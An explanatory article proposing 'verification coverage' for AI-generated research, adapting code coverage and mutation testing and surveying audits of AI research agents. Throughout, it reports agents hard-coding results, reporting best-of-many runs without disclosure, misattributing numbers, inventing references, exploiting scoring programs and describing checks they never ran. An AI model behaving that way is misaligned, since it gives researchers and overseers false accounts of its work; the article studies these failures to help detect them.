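# Verification coverage: measuring how much of an AI-generated research paper has been checked

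## Code coverage, mutation testing and the case for measuring checks on AI research

Verification coverage is a proposed measure of how much of a research paper someone has checked. It is the number of claims checked divided by the number of claims counted, so a paper with 32 of its 40 claims checked has 80% coverage. It is meant mostly for papers that AI systems write or help to write. The proposal has no single author. It is modeled on measures used in software engineering, and people writing about AI in science have since added parts, including a name for the backlog of unchecked work and a few narrower ratios.

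Software engineers have long used two such measures. Code coverage, which Joan Miller and Clifford Maloney first described in print in 1963, is the share of a program that runs when its tests run. Mutation testing, which Richard Lipton proposed as a student in 1971, estimates whether those tests would detect a fault. A program can score very high on code coverage and very low on mutation testing.

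### Statement coverage, branch coverage and assertions

Suppose a library charges $2 for each day that a book is late, up to a maximum of $20. In the programming language Python the rule might look like this:

```python
def late_fee(days):
    fee = 2 * days
    if days > 10:
        fee = 20
    return fee
```

The function body has four statements. A test calls the function with some input and asserts what the result should be, for example that `late_fee(12)` equals 20. The test fails if the assertion is false.

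Statement coverage is the share of statements that at least one test runs. The call `late_fee(12)` runs all four statements, so that test alone gives 100% statement coverage. Branch coverage is stricter because each decision in the program has to go both ways. With an input of 12, the condition `days > 10` is true, so the test covers only one of the two branches, or 50%. Adding a test with `late_fee(3)` raises branch coverage to 100%.

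Deleting the assertions but keeping the calls would leave both figures at 100%, because the same lines would still run. Someone could then change the maximum fee from 20 to 200 and every test would still pass. *Assertion Free Testing* (2004), a note on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, retells a friend-of-a-friend story about a consultancy that wrote tests for every public method of a large system and proudly showed the client that they all passed. None of the tests contained an assertion. According to the note, such tests still have some use, because some faults crash a program as soon as the faulty line runs.

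A wrong assertion is probably a more common problem. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, examined 14,320 tests that four language models had written for Java functions, and attributed 15.6% of the test failures to assertions that expected the wrong answer. Those tests can still add to code coverage. The paper also cites "checked coverage", an older refinement by Schuler and Zeller that counts a statement only if it ran and influenced an assertion. For the library function, checked coverage is zero for a suite without assertions, and three statements out of four for a suite whose only assertion is that `late_fee(12)` equals 20. The remaining statement, `fee = 2 * days`, runs, but the program then replaces its result of 24 with 20, so the assertion doesn't test whether that line is right.

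### Killing a mutant

Mutation testing also exposes this weakness. A tool makes one small change to a copy of the program, called a mutant, and runs the existing tests on it. If a test's outcome changes, that test has killed the mutant. If every test still passes, the mutant survives, and the testers have learned about a fault that their tests would miss.

Changing the `*` in the first line to `+` creates a mutant that returns 5 for a book that is three days late, where the original returns 6, so a test asserting that `late_fee(3)` equals 6 kills it. The test with 12 days runs the altered line but doesn't kill the mutant. The fee is briefly 14 when it should be 24, but then the maximum of 20 replaces both values, so both versions return 20. A test that runs a faulty line therefore detects the fault only if the line produces a wrong value and that value survives until an assertion checks it.

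Here are five mutants of the function, run against two tests, one asserting that `late_fee(3)` equals 6 and the other that `late_fee(12)` equals 20.

| Change | `late_fee(3)` | `late_fee(12)` | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `2 * days` becomes `2 + days` | 5 | 20 | killed |
| `days > 10` becomes `days < 10` | 20 | 24 | killed |
| `fee = 20` becomes `fee = 21` | 6 | 21 | killed |
| `days > 10` becomes `days > 11` | 6 | 20 | survives |
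| `days > 10` becomes `days >= 10` | 6 | 20 | cannot be killed |

The mutant in the fourth row wrongly charges $22 for a book that is eleven days late, but neither test covers eleven days. The mutant in the last row has no fault. It calculates the fee differently from the original only at exactly ten days, when both programs charge $20, so no test could tell them apart. Testers call such a mutant equivalent.

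*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) defines the mutation score as the number of mutants killed divided by the number of non-equivalent mutants, those that change what the program does. The two tests above kill three of the four non-equivalent mutants, so they score 75%. A third test asserting that `late_fee(11)` equals 20 would raise the score to 100%. The suite without assertions kills none of the four and scores zero, even though its statement and branch coverage are both 100%.

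If the equivalent mutant stayed in the denominator, even a perfect set of tests could score at most four out of five. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* that equivalent mutants make up between 4% and 39% of all mutants in real-world development, and that no algorithm can identify them in every case. So the denominator of a mutation score is partly a matter of judgement, even though programs are formal objects that a machine can run.

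The method also applies to code that produces research results. In *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software*, Shulepov (2026) altered choices such as the random seed or how a project split its data, and found that the projects' own validation routines detected 2 of the 23 alterations that changed behaviour. The equivalent for a written paper is the planted error, a mistake someone inserts on purpose to see whether checkers find it.

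### Why the question arises for research

Monthly submissions to arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). They took eight years to double, then roughly doubled again in two. As a stopgap, arXiv tightened its limit on how often one person may submit from October 1, 2026. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) put that month's total at 42,000. Submissions are only a rough measure of the number of claims, and not all of them involve AI, though Boboris names AI tools as one cause of the increase.

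AI has sped up the production of research more than its evaluation. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) write in *Managing Verification Debt* that a model can produce a literature review, a derivation or a data analysis within moments, but checking whether it is reliable may mean reading the original sources, reproducing a result or running an experiment. This takes time even if the output proves sound. The length of the output is a poor guide to the work involved, because a brief answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) uses an older distinction from the philosophy of science to argue that AI has accelerated discovery (coming up with ideas) far more than justification (establishing that they hold).

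Even if AI did all the checking and did it well, measuring coverage would still be useful, because readers would need to know which claims had been checked. Celik and Al-Hashimi accept that better models will help with checking, but expect the same models to produce more material that needs it. Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, say that automated checkers still miss many serious errors, and that people must take responsibility for what enters the scientific record however good the checkers become. Their second argument concerns accountability, so a reader who only wants to know whether a result is true could reasonably set it aside.

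Verification debt is Celik and Al-Hashimi's term for the backlog of validation work that remains before anyone can rely on a claim, method or result. Even a true claim carries this debt if the grounds for relying on it are missing. They also hold that delay alone creates no debt. A researcher may keep an untested idea from a chatbot in a notebook for months without harming science, as long as the idea is clearly provisional. The debt begins when the researcher designs an experiment around the idea or uses it as a premise for another claim. Each further step that depends on the idea makes an error more damaging and the original basis harder to reconstruct.

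Celik and Al-Hashimi's large-scale example comes from mathematics. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated manuscripts across 372 families of problems, while mathematicians were still working through the long manuscript on the Navier–Stokes equations that it had published a month earlier. OpenAI listed the results as being at different stages of verification, and some entries were later revised or withdrawn. By Celik and Al-Hashimi's definition, an unread manuscript in that collection creates no debt until another mathematician cites its theorem as established.

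The debt metaphor has a limit, which they acknowledge. A financial debt can be paid off, but research never puts every proposition beyond doubt, and trying to do so would bring it to a halt. They recommend settling the claims behind each consequential decision before making it, or having a named person accept the risk. The same limit is a difficulty for any plain coverage figure. Full coverage may be the wrong target, and a paper at 60% may be in better shape than one at 90% if none of its other claims depend on the unchecked ones.

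Checks on a paper often leave no public record. Zong and Zhang imagine a paper with a theorem and an experiment. One researcher checks the key lemma, another runs the code, and a reading group notices that the authors compared their method with an unsuitable baseline. Their findings end up in private notes, referee reports and social media posts, so the next reader has to start again. Readers of a mathematical paper presume that the authors verified their own proof, but as Tian and Narayanan (2026) observe in *From Formulation to Articulation*, this does not tell them which steps the authors checked or how. The presumption was tolerable when authors worked out each step themselves, but it is much weaker when a model supplied the argument. Tian and Narayanan want authors to state the level of verification explicitly. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), readers also cannot easily see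 how each reported number was produced in papers by AI research agents, which are systems that run experiments and write up the results largely on their own.

Peer reviewers are badly placed to make up for this. Celik and Al-Hashimi argue that if the authors have not dealt with the debate before submission, it passes to reviewers, who have less time than the authors and know less about how the work was done.

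### The ratio and its undefined parts

The proposal fits on one line:

verification coverage = claims checked ÷ claims counted

For example, a hypothetical paper might have 40 claims: 24 background facts, 10 reported numbers, 4 claims about method and 2 conclusions. If someone has checked all 24 background facts and 8 of the numbers, and nothing else, coverage is 32 ÷ 40, or 80%. That sounds high, even though nobody has checked the paper's methods or conclusions.

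Three things in the ratio lack an agreed definition, and software engineers hardly have to think about any of them.

- What is a claim? The grammar of Python settles where one statement ends and the next begins, so a tool can count them. A working definition for research is a single statement that can be true or false on its own. But a sentence reporting that a method beat its rival on three datasets could be one claim or three, and the denominator changes accordingly.
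- What is a check? A line of code either ran or did not. For research, a check is a procedure that could have shown the claim to be wrong, and that someone carried out and recorded. Rerunning an experiment meets that description, and so does comparing a number in the text with a log file, though the two would expose very different mistakes. Celik and Al-Hashimi warn that "a recorded check may conceal superficial examination", which is the assertion-free test over again.
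- How much does each claim matter? Statement coverage treats all lines alike. If the research ratio does the same, a date in the introduction counts for as much as the main conclusion. Verification debt suggests one way to set the weights, by how much else depends on a claim, which requires a map of those dependencies.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) has the nearest existing formula. It defines "provenance coverage" as the number of claims with a complete traceable path back to their sources, divided by all claims. Provenance is the record of which run, source or step a claim came from. This is a suitable kind of ratio, but it counts claims that can be traced, whether or not anyone has checked them. A paper could score 100% even if nobody had followed any of the paths. Rasheed and colleagues recognise part of this problem and add a separate measure of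 whether the cited sources support the claims. *ScientistOne* (2026) uses a narrower ratio, the "Claim Provenance Rate", which is the share of a paper's quantitative claims that match an entry in the experimental log. For the 40-claim paper, the denominator would be the ten reported numbers, so the conclusions would not be counted.

Zong and Zhang want institutions to "make missing coverage visible" and to direct checkers towards neglected claims, but they give no formula for coverage. No standard measure exists, so two groups could each report 80% coverage for the same paper after checking different claims in different ways.

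## Which claims are counted

If a claim has to be true or false on its own, questions and hopes for future work don't count, but some other sentences are harder to classify. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), three annotators marked which of 6,490 sentences in answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot contained a factual claim. Their agreement rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final round, after they discussed their disagreements, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

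### Splitting a sentence into claims

Suppose the abstract of a paper contains this sentence: "The new filter caught more spam than the old one in both English and Spanish, and it ran twice as fast." One way to split it is by clause, which gives two claims:

1. The new filter caught more spam than the old one in both English and Spanish.
2. It ran twice as fast.

Another is to separate the languages as well, which gives three:

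1. The new filter caught more spam than the old one in English.
2. It caught more spam than the old one in Spanish.
3. It ran twice as fast.

Suppose a researcher reruns the spam tests in both languages but doesn't time them. The same work covers one claim out of two (50%) under the first split and two out of three (67%) under the second. A reader who also counts a separate speed claim for each language would get four claims, and coverage would be 50% again.

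Splitting sentences as finely as possible doesn't settle which claims to count, because there is no clear place to stop. In Metropolitansky and Larson's example, a sentence saying that California and New York banned plastic bags divides into one claim for each state, but it also implies that at least one state has a ban and that California exists. Human evaluators in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a method called FActScore produced heavily overlapping claims, some as trivial as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date". Confirming a claim like that would still increase the number of checked claims.

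Metropolitansky and Larson ran four extraction tools on the Copilot answers, all using the same language model. Claimify is their own tool.

| Tool | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the source | Sentences with a claim where the tool found one | Sentences without a claim that the tool left alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 99.6% | 2.7% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 99.5% | 6.5% |
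| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 93.9% | 88.3% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 67.8% | 97.9% |

The longest list of claims is almost four times as long as the shortest. DnD and SAFE have no instructions for sentences without factual claims, so they extract something from nearly all such sentences, while VeriScore extracts nothing from about a third of the sentences that do contain a claim. About one in nine of DnD's claims doesn't follow from the text, so a coverage figure based on its list would include claims the author never made.

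A claim's meaning can also change when a tool extracts it from its sentence. Suppose a sentence says that somebody on a podcast about electric cars supports government regulation. A tool might record only that he supports government regulation. A checker could then find that he opposes regulating AI and mark the claim false, though the original sentence was true.

The splitting method also affects measured accuracy. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) applied several methods to the same set of biographies and got different numbers of claims and different scores for factual precision. A coverage figure therefore needs to be reported with its splitting method, and two papers' figures are comparable only if the same method produced both lists. It also seems wise to fix the list before checking starts, if only because authors could otherwise choose the split that gives them the best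 figure.

### Three ratios

The 40-claim example in the previous section works only if someone has already decided which claims to count. Its plain coverage of 80% is an average over very different groups of claims.

| Kind of claim | Counted | Checked | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Background facts | 24 | 24 | 100% |
| Reported numbers | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Claims about method | 4 | 0 | 0% |
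| Conclusions | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| All claims | 40 | 32 | 80% |

A tool that split each of the four method claims into three would count 48 claims instead of 40, and coverage would fall to 32 ÷ 48, or 67%.

Plain coverage is easy to confuse with two other ratios. Suppose the authors of the 40-claim paper released no code, so that nobody outside the project can check the four claims about method. The other 36 claims are checkable. Then:

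- the share of claims that can be checked at all is 36 ÷ 40, or 90%;
- the share of checkable claims that someone has checked is 32 ÷ 36, or 89%;
- the share of all claims that someone has checked is 32 ÷ 40, or 80%.

The last of these, verification coverage, is the product of the other two. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, reports all three on its coverage page.

If the authors now release their code, all 40 claims become checkable. The first ratio rises to 100%, the second falls from 89% to 80%, and the third, coverage, stays at 80% because nobody has checked any more claims. A paper that reported only the second ratio would therefore look worse after its authors released their code. Reporting only coverage would hide why claims remain unchecked, which matters to anyone deciding whether to ask for more files or more checkers.

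For AI research systems, the record of what happened during a run is often missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of 24 such systems, found that 83% had released their code but only 38% had released execution traces or random seeds (the starting values that let someone repeat a run with the same random choices). Without these, a reader can often run the code but can't tell whether a different result means the reported number was wrong.

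None of the three ratios measures how many claims turned out to be true. A claim that failed its check still counts as checked, so a paper could have full coverage even if every claim in it were false.

### FabScore

*FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checked, claim by claim, 144 AI-generated papers that came with code. Three automated research systems, AI Scientist, MLR-Agent and FARS, wrote 90 of them. The other 54 were submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI system as the main author.

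A coding agent, which is a language model that can read files and run programs, checks each paper in four stages. It first lists the claims, which are every number in the tables, every figure, and the numerical results in the text of the results section. It then reads the code and any saved logs, which is enough to settle some claims. Next, it runs the experiments behind the remaining claims where it can. Finally, it gives each claim one of six verdicts. Across all the papers, it listed 6,978 claims.

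| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verified | Code, logs or a new run support the claim | 50.0% |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from those in the paper | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure from the one in the paper | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The reported result differs from the logs or from a new run | 3.0% |
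| No code files | The agent finds no relevant code | 28.8%, together with the next row |
| Insufficient evidence | Some relevant code exists, but not enough for a decision | |

The three kinds of fabrication add up to 21.2%. "Fabrication" here means a mismatch, whatever its cause, so an ordinary programming bug can count. A claim with several mismatches gets the label that comes first in the order data, experiment, result. One conference submission defined a success rate as the share of attempts in which a system reached its goal, but its evaluation script set the rate to 0.85 and added random noise. Such simulated or hard-coded values accounted for 44.6% of the experiment fabrications.

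Under the three ratios, coverage is 71.2%, the share of listed claims on which the agent reached a definite verdict. The 50% that it verified is a pass rate over all the listed claims. Chen and colleagues say that some claims were unverifiable because code was missing, and others because the agent can't practically repeat very long experiments. Whether a claim can be checked therefore depends partly on who is checking it and how much computing time they have.

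Six researchers reviewed the 144 claims that the agent, Claude Code, had flagged as fabricated in 30 of the papers, and confirmed 142. They did not search for fabrications it had missed, because finding them all by hand would take too much work. It probably missed many, since a second agent, Codex, flagged 337 claims in the same papers, of which the reviewers confirmed 270. Chen and colleagues used Claude Code for the full set because it raised fewer false alarms, so 21.2% may well be an underestimate.

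The overall rate also depends on how many claims each paper contributed. Accepted conference papers supplied about 90 claims each and MLR-Agent's papers about 18, so the accepted papers make up 19% of the papers but 35% of the claims. Rates for individual sources ranged from 0.4% of claims for FARS, the newest system, to 53.6% for MLR-Agent. Counting papers instead of claims also changes the result, since 59.3% of the accepted submissions and 81.5% of the rejected ones contained at least one fabrication.

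The first-stage instructions require the agent to skip qualitative statements such as "significant improvement", even if they are the main finding. It also skips captions, experimental settings such as the number of training examples, and any claim in running text outside the results section. Background facts and conclusions in words are not counted, and the agent considers claims about method only when comparing the code with the procedure behind a reported number. Each number in a table is a claim, but a figure is one claim however many points it plots, so forty results would add forty claims if presented in a table but only one if presented in a graph.

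Under these rules, the 40-claim paper has at most ten claims, its reported numbers. Someone has checked eight of them, so coverage is again 80%, but only by coincidence. This restriction is reasonable for a tool that tests numbers against code, but it means that a fabrication rate from FabScore describes only a paper's numerical results.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a false claim that FabScore's rules would probably leave out. An AI agent's report said it had catalogued 30 annotations in one text and 14 assertions in another as a robustness check. Its code contained no such catalogue, only 21 features that the agent had scored itself. An AI grader gave the report full marks. The numbers 30 and 14 describe the supposed check's method, not a performance result, so an extractor following the rules would have reason to skip them.

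### What the paper leaves out

A better extractor could add claims of that kind. It could not add what the paper never mentions.

An AI agent could train the same model 20 times, changing only the random seed, and report only the best score as its method's result. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 2, the best of the 20 will be about 73.7 on average. A checker could then find 73.7 in the log, attached to the right model and dataset, and mark the claim as checked. The number is accurate, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how well the method usually works.

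Something similar happened in InnovationEval, a test run by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to discover a machine learning technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen, and the best efforts achieved 15% of that paper's improvement (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). According to *Beyond fabrication*, agents repeated near-identical training runs many times and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluation excluded selection beyond the task's scope.

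Selection may also be built into a research system. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studied how two systems decide which experiment to pursue or report. Machine learning researchers normally keep a test set aside for one final measurement, because choosing between experiments by their test scores inflates the winner's score. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments, ranked by their training and validation scores, and then reversed the test scores so that the worst candidate had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst candidate before the reversal, but chose it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

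Readers of the finished paper are unlikely to notice this. Luo and colleagues asked an AI auditor to identify selective reporting in a set of projects, half of which had it. The auditor was 53.5% accurate with the paper alone, barely better than chance, and 70% accurate when it also had the logs and code.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which the researchers read the raw model calls and all the code that the agents had committed. They found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more compelling conclusion. Two cases are a small sample, but the review was unusually thorough, and it's a reason not to assume that an agent that leaves runs unreported is always concealing something.

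An auditor can at least count unreported runs if a record of them exists. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a set-up in which the agent commits its plans before running the experiments that use them, and can add to its records but not alter earlier entries. The records include every call to an outside model, with its cost. An auditor could compare such records with the paper and list the experiments the paper omits. The comparison would not reveal that someone had launched the whole agent ten times and published the best paper, unless the records of all ten launches were available.

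Some omissions don't appear in any log. The spam filter paper may depend on the assumption that next year's spam will look like last year's. If this was never written down and no experiment was run on newer spam, neither the list of claims nor the list of runs will show these omissions.

### Counting the ways a study could fail

The alternative is to list possible problems and count how many somebody has looked for. Developers of self-driving cars do something like this because they can't list every situation a car will meet. In coverage-driven verification, engineers choose a few dimensions, such as the weather, the type of road and the behaviour of other drivers, and combine them into cells such as snow on a roundabout. They then simulate many drives, vary everything else at random, and record how often each cell came up and how often the car failed there. Four kinds of weather and five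 types of road make 20 cells. If 15 of them have come up often enough, coverage is 75%.

For a machine learning paper, the four problems that Luo and colleagues tested for could serve as a first list: unrepresentative benchmarks, data leakage (test data getting into training), misleading metrics, and reporting only the best runs. Suppose the 40-claim paper contains three experiments. Checking each experiment for all four problems takes 12 checks. If checkers have looked for leakage in all three experiments and for unreported runs in one, they have done 4 of the 12, or 33%, compared with the paper's 80% coverage by claims.

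This count has two advantages over a count of claims. A problem can be on the list even if no sentence in the paper refers to it, and authors can't shorten the list by writing less.

Several lists of this kind already exist, though they were compiled for other purposes. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) develops a codebook of errors in policy evaluation research and uses it to measure how well AI systems detect mistakes. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices that researchers can make after seeing results, such as removing runs, repeating failed queries or leaving out pilot studies. *Autonomous Research Agents* has a checklist that links each item authors should disclose to the problem it would help expose. For example, it links seeds and traces to runs that nobody can reproduce.

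These lists can be incomplete too. Luo and colleagues say so about their own four problems, and one of their experiments illustrates it. To test for leakage, they secretly gave wrong labels to 20% or 30% of the test examples, so that a sound method should score no more than about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. The researchers found no leakage in those runs. The system had instead used a small part of the data or invented a new dataset, and the finished papers did not always disclose this. An auditor using only the four-item list could have correctly ruled out leakage and still missed why the score was meaningless.

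Engineers who test vehicles expect this and refine their dimensions as they learn from failures. A research list would have to grow in the same way, which is presumably why Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott give their codebook version numbers. Each addition would lower the coverage of papers already examined. In the example above, adding undisclosed changes to the data as a fifth problem would bring the total to 15 cells, and coverage would drop from 33% to 27% until somebody checked for such changes.

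## What counts as a check

Checks differ widely in the errors they can expose. Suppose the spam filter paper reports that its new filter caught 94.2% of the spam in the English test set, and cites an earlier study with a similar result. Here are six checks on that passage, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | An error it could reveal | An error it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cited source exists | There is no such study | The study is real but found the opposite |
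| The source supports the claim | The study found the opposite | The new paper's own figure is wrong |
| The number appears in the files | Nobody ever computed 94.2% | 94.2% was the old filter's score |
| The number comes from the right run | 94.2% was the old filter's score | The code no longer produces that score |
| The code reruns to the same result | The score depended on a setting that the authors lost | A bug raises the score every time |
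| An independent replication agrees | The result depended on a bug or on one dataset | Both teams made the same mistake |

Passing a strong check doesn't make the weaker ones unnecessary. A paper whose code reruns perfectly may still cite a study that doesn't exist.

### Citations

Looking up references is easy to automate. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* describes an audit that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues published as a letter to The Lancet. They checked 97.1 million references in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,406 references to papers that do not exist, spread across 2,810 papers. That is about one reference in 22,000, but the share of papers with at least one such reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

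Even this check involves some judgement. The team used AI to tell invented references from badly formatted ones, such as those with shortened titles, and validated the method on 500 records. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter left out a lot of detail about how the method worked.

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called invented references "low-hanging fruit". He thinks the bigger problem is AI-generated citations that are partly real but inaccurate, biased or incomplete, which nobody can yet detect reliably. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) requires that every claim have a recorded chain of evidence and that the chain support the claim. Searching a bibliography tests only part of the first requirement.

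Testing the second half means comparing the claim with the passage it relies on. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, built a research system that saves those passages as it works, then audited its output. In one project, 38 of 43 claims about earlier work agreed with their sources, one did not, and the records for the other four lacked enough information to tell. In a typical mismatch, a paper cites a finding that held under restricted conditions to support a broader claim.

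### Numbers from the wrong run

A number in a paper can be wrong without being fabricated. *Beyond fabrication* measured how often this happens, using papers from the public benchmark Into the Unknown. Nine AI agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. An AI judge graded each submission four times, and only 21 of the 135 passed its test of research integrity.

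The re-analysis of those judgments found little outright cheating, and the criterion for hard-coded values failed in only 1% of cases. But criteria that compared the paper with the code failed 52% of the time, and criteria that traced reported numbers to recorded results failed 38% of the time. One paper claimed 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten random seeds when the agent had run nine.

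The researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, leaving 211 reported results.

| Label | Meaning | Results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traceable | A file gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value exists, but for another experiment, metric or run | 47 |
| Not found | No available file supports the value | 6 |

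Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were in the agent's own files. The sample over-represented well-documented numbers, and correcting for this lowers the figure to 81%. But a number in the files can measure something different from what the paper says. In one paper, the error given for a new method was a standard deviation from a different run. In another, the figure of 1.57 for a quantum circuit's overhead matched only a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. The six numbers that the researchers couldn't find may not have been invented, since an agent can compute a value without saving it.

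The obvious automated test, searching the result files for the reported number, misses most of these errors. It accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in the other, because result files contain so many numbers that almost any value matches one of them. When the researchers changed each reported value by seven units in its last decimal place (from 0.8749 to 0.8756, for instance), 88% of the changed values still appeared somewhere in the files.

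Their own checker also tests whether the number belongs to the result the paper describes. It uses no AI model and works in three steps.

1. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported value.
2. It scores each entry by how many words its label shares with the text around the number in the paper.
3. It repeats the scoring for ten false values close to the real one. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.

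The score in the second step is

score = shared words ÷ √(words in either text × words in the paper's text)

If the paper's text has six distinct content words and the label has four, with three in common, together they contain seven distinct words, and the score is 3 ÷ √(7 × 6), or 0.46. The checker certifies a number if its best score is at least 0.12 and is higher than the score of every false value.

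One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749, which matched an entry of 0.87487 labelled as half-chain entropy in bits. The match scored 0.38, no false value scored as high, and the checker certified it. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which occurred 24 times in the files. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result. The human label was "wrong source".

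Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, 78 (92%) were traceable. A certificate is therefore good evidence of where a number came from, but it does not show whether the experiment was sound. However, the checker certifies only about 23% of results. An AI model that saw the same evidence recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. On claims that the researchers had not used for tuning, the two methods both accepted 52 numbers, 51 of which were traceable.

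The labels came from two members of the research team and one benchmark, so the four-in-five figure may not hold for other agents or fields. Searching for a number is a weak check more generally, because the weakness comes from the size of the files.

### Unchecked and false

An estimated 57% of the numbers that the checker left uncertified in one sample, and 72% in the other, were traceable. Reading "not certified" as "wrong" would therefore have been a mistake for most of them, so "unchecked" and "false" need separate labels.

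Wang and colleagues label claims as supported, drifted (the claim conflicts with its evidence) or unverifiable (the records don't settle it). When they searched more widely for evidence on 198 unverifiable cases, 135 turned out to be supported, 35 had drifted and 28 remained unresolved. An AI model made most of these judgements. Human reviewers looked at 20 selected cases and kept 14 of the labels.

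Their headline rate, however, adds drifted and unverifiable claims together. One rival system had a rate of 100% because all 16 claims about how it had implemented its method were unverifiable. The audit found no conflict in any of them, but a reader who saw only the percentage would be unlikely to guess that.

A coverage report can give separate counts of the claims that passed, failed and remain unchecked. For a 40-claim paper with ten reported numbers, it might list seven of those numbers as passed, one as failed and two as unchecked. A claim should count as unchecked if a tool examined it but reached no verdict. Otherwise authors could run a cautious tool over the whole paper, get verdicts on a quarter of the claims, and report full coverage.

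Whether a claim passes also depends on who checks it. In *Beyond fabrication*, a second AI judge, with a different model and different supporting software, graded 30 of the submissions by the same criteria and passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge had passed 6. Each judge was very consistent when it repeated its own grading, so running either one again would not have revealed the difference. Nobody has established which judge was closer to an expert's opinion, so a coverage report should at least name the checker.

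### Rerunning the code

The audit in *ScientistOne* covered 75 papers from five AI research systems. Each system wrote three papers on each of five problems in computer systems, such as finding the cheapest way to copy data between cloud providers. The audit made four checks:

- It reran the submitted code and compared the result with the score in the paper.
- AI models read the code for violations of the task's rules, such as exploiting the program that calculates the score.
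- It looked up every reference in scholarly databases.
- AI models compared the paper's description of its method with the code.

People then reviewed everything that the first three checks had flagged, and a sample of the judgements about methods.

| System | Scores reproduced | Papers that broke the rules | Invented references | Methods that matched the code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
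| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The last row warrants some caution because the Google Cloud researchers who built ScientistOne also designed the audit. They also had to adapt the other systems to the tasks. AI Scientist v2 fit the tasks so badly that they advise against comparing its results on rules and methods with the others'.

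DeepScientist shows why one check can't replace another. Its scores almost always reproduced, but a fifth of its references were made up and two thirds of its papers misdescribed their method. An auditor who only reran the code would have rated it almost as highly as ScientistOne.

Some of the scoring programs give slightly different results each time, so the auditors allowed a tolerance when deciding whether a score had reproduced. They ran each program five times and allowed a difference of 1%, or three standard deviations as a share of the average, whichever was larger. If the average was 200 and the standard deviation was 2, the tolerance was 3%, and a reported score from 194 to 206 counted as reproduced. They left out one of the five problems because its score depends on the computer's speed, so each system has 12 papers in that column rather than 15.

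The reruns failed for several reasons. In four of its seven failures, AI Scientist v2 had reported the best score from another stage of the project. One paper reported 25.39, but the submitted code scored 22.79, and the higher figure came from a test with part of the method removed. This is another case of misattribution, and the rerun revealed it without a search of the files. Some of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed because helper files were missing. Such a crash leaves the score unchecked, but the table counts it as a failure.

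As it writes, ScientistOne also tags each sentence that contains a number with a line of its experimental log. Of 639 numbers in its 15 papers, 627 (98.1%) matched the tagged line. Most of the 12 mismatches were extraction errors, such as reading the memory size of a chip as a result, and the researchers found at most four real mismatches. Naming the line in advance is stricter than searching a whole log for a match. But the test checks only whether the two numbers are within 5% of each other, so 83 in the paper would match 80 in the log even if the line described a different experiment.

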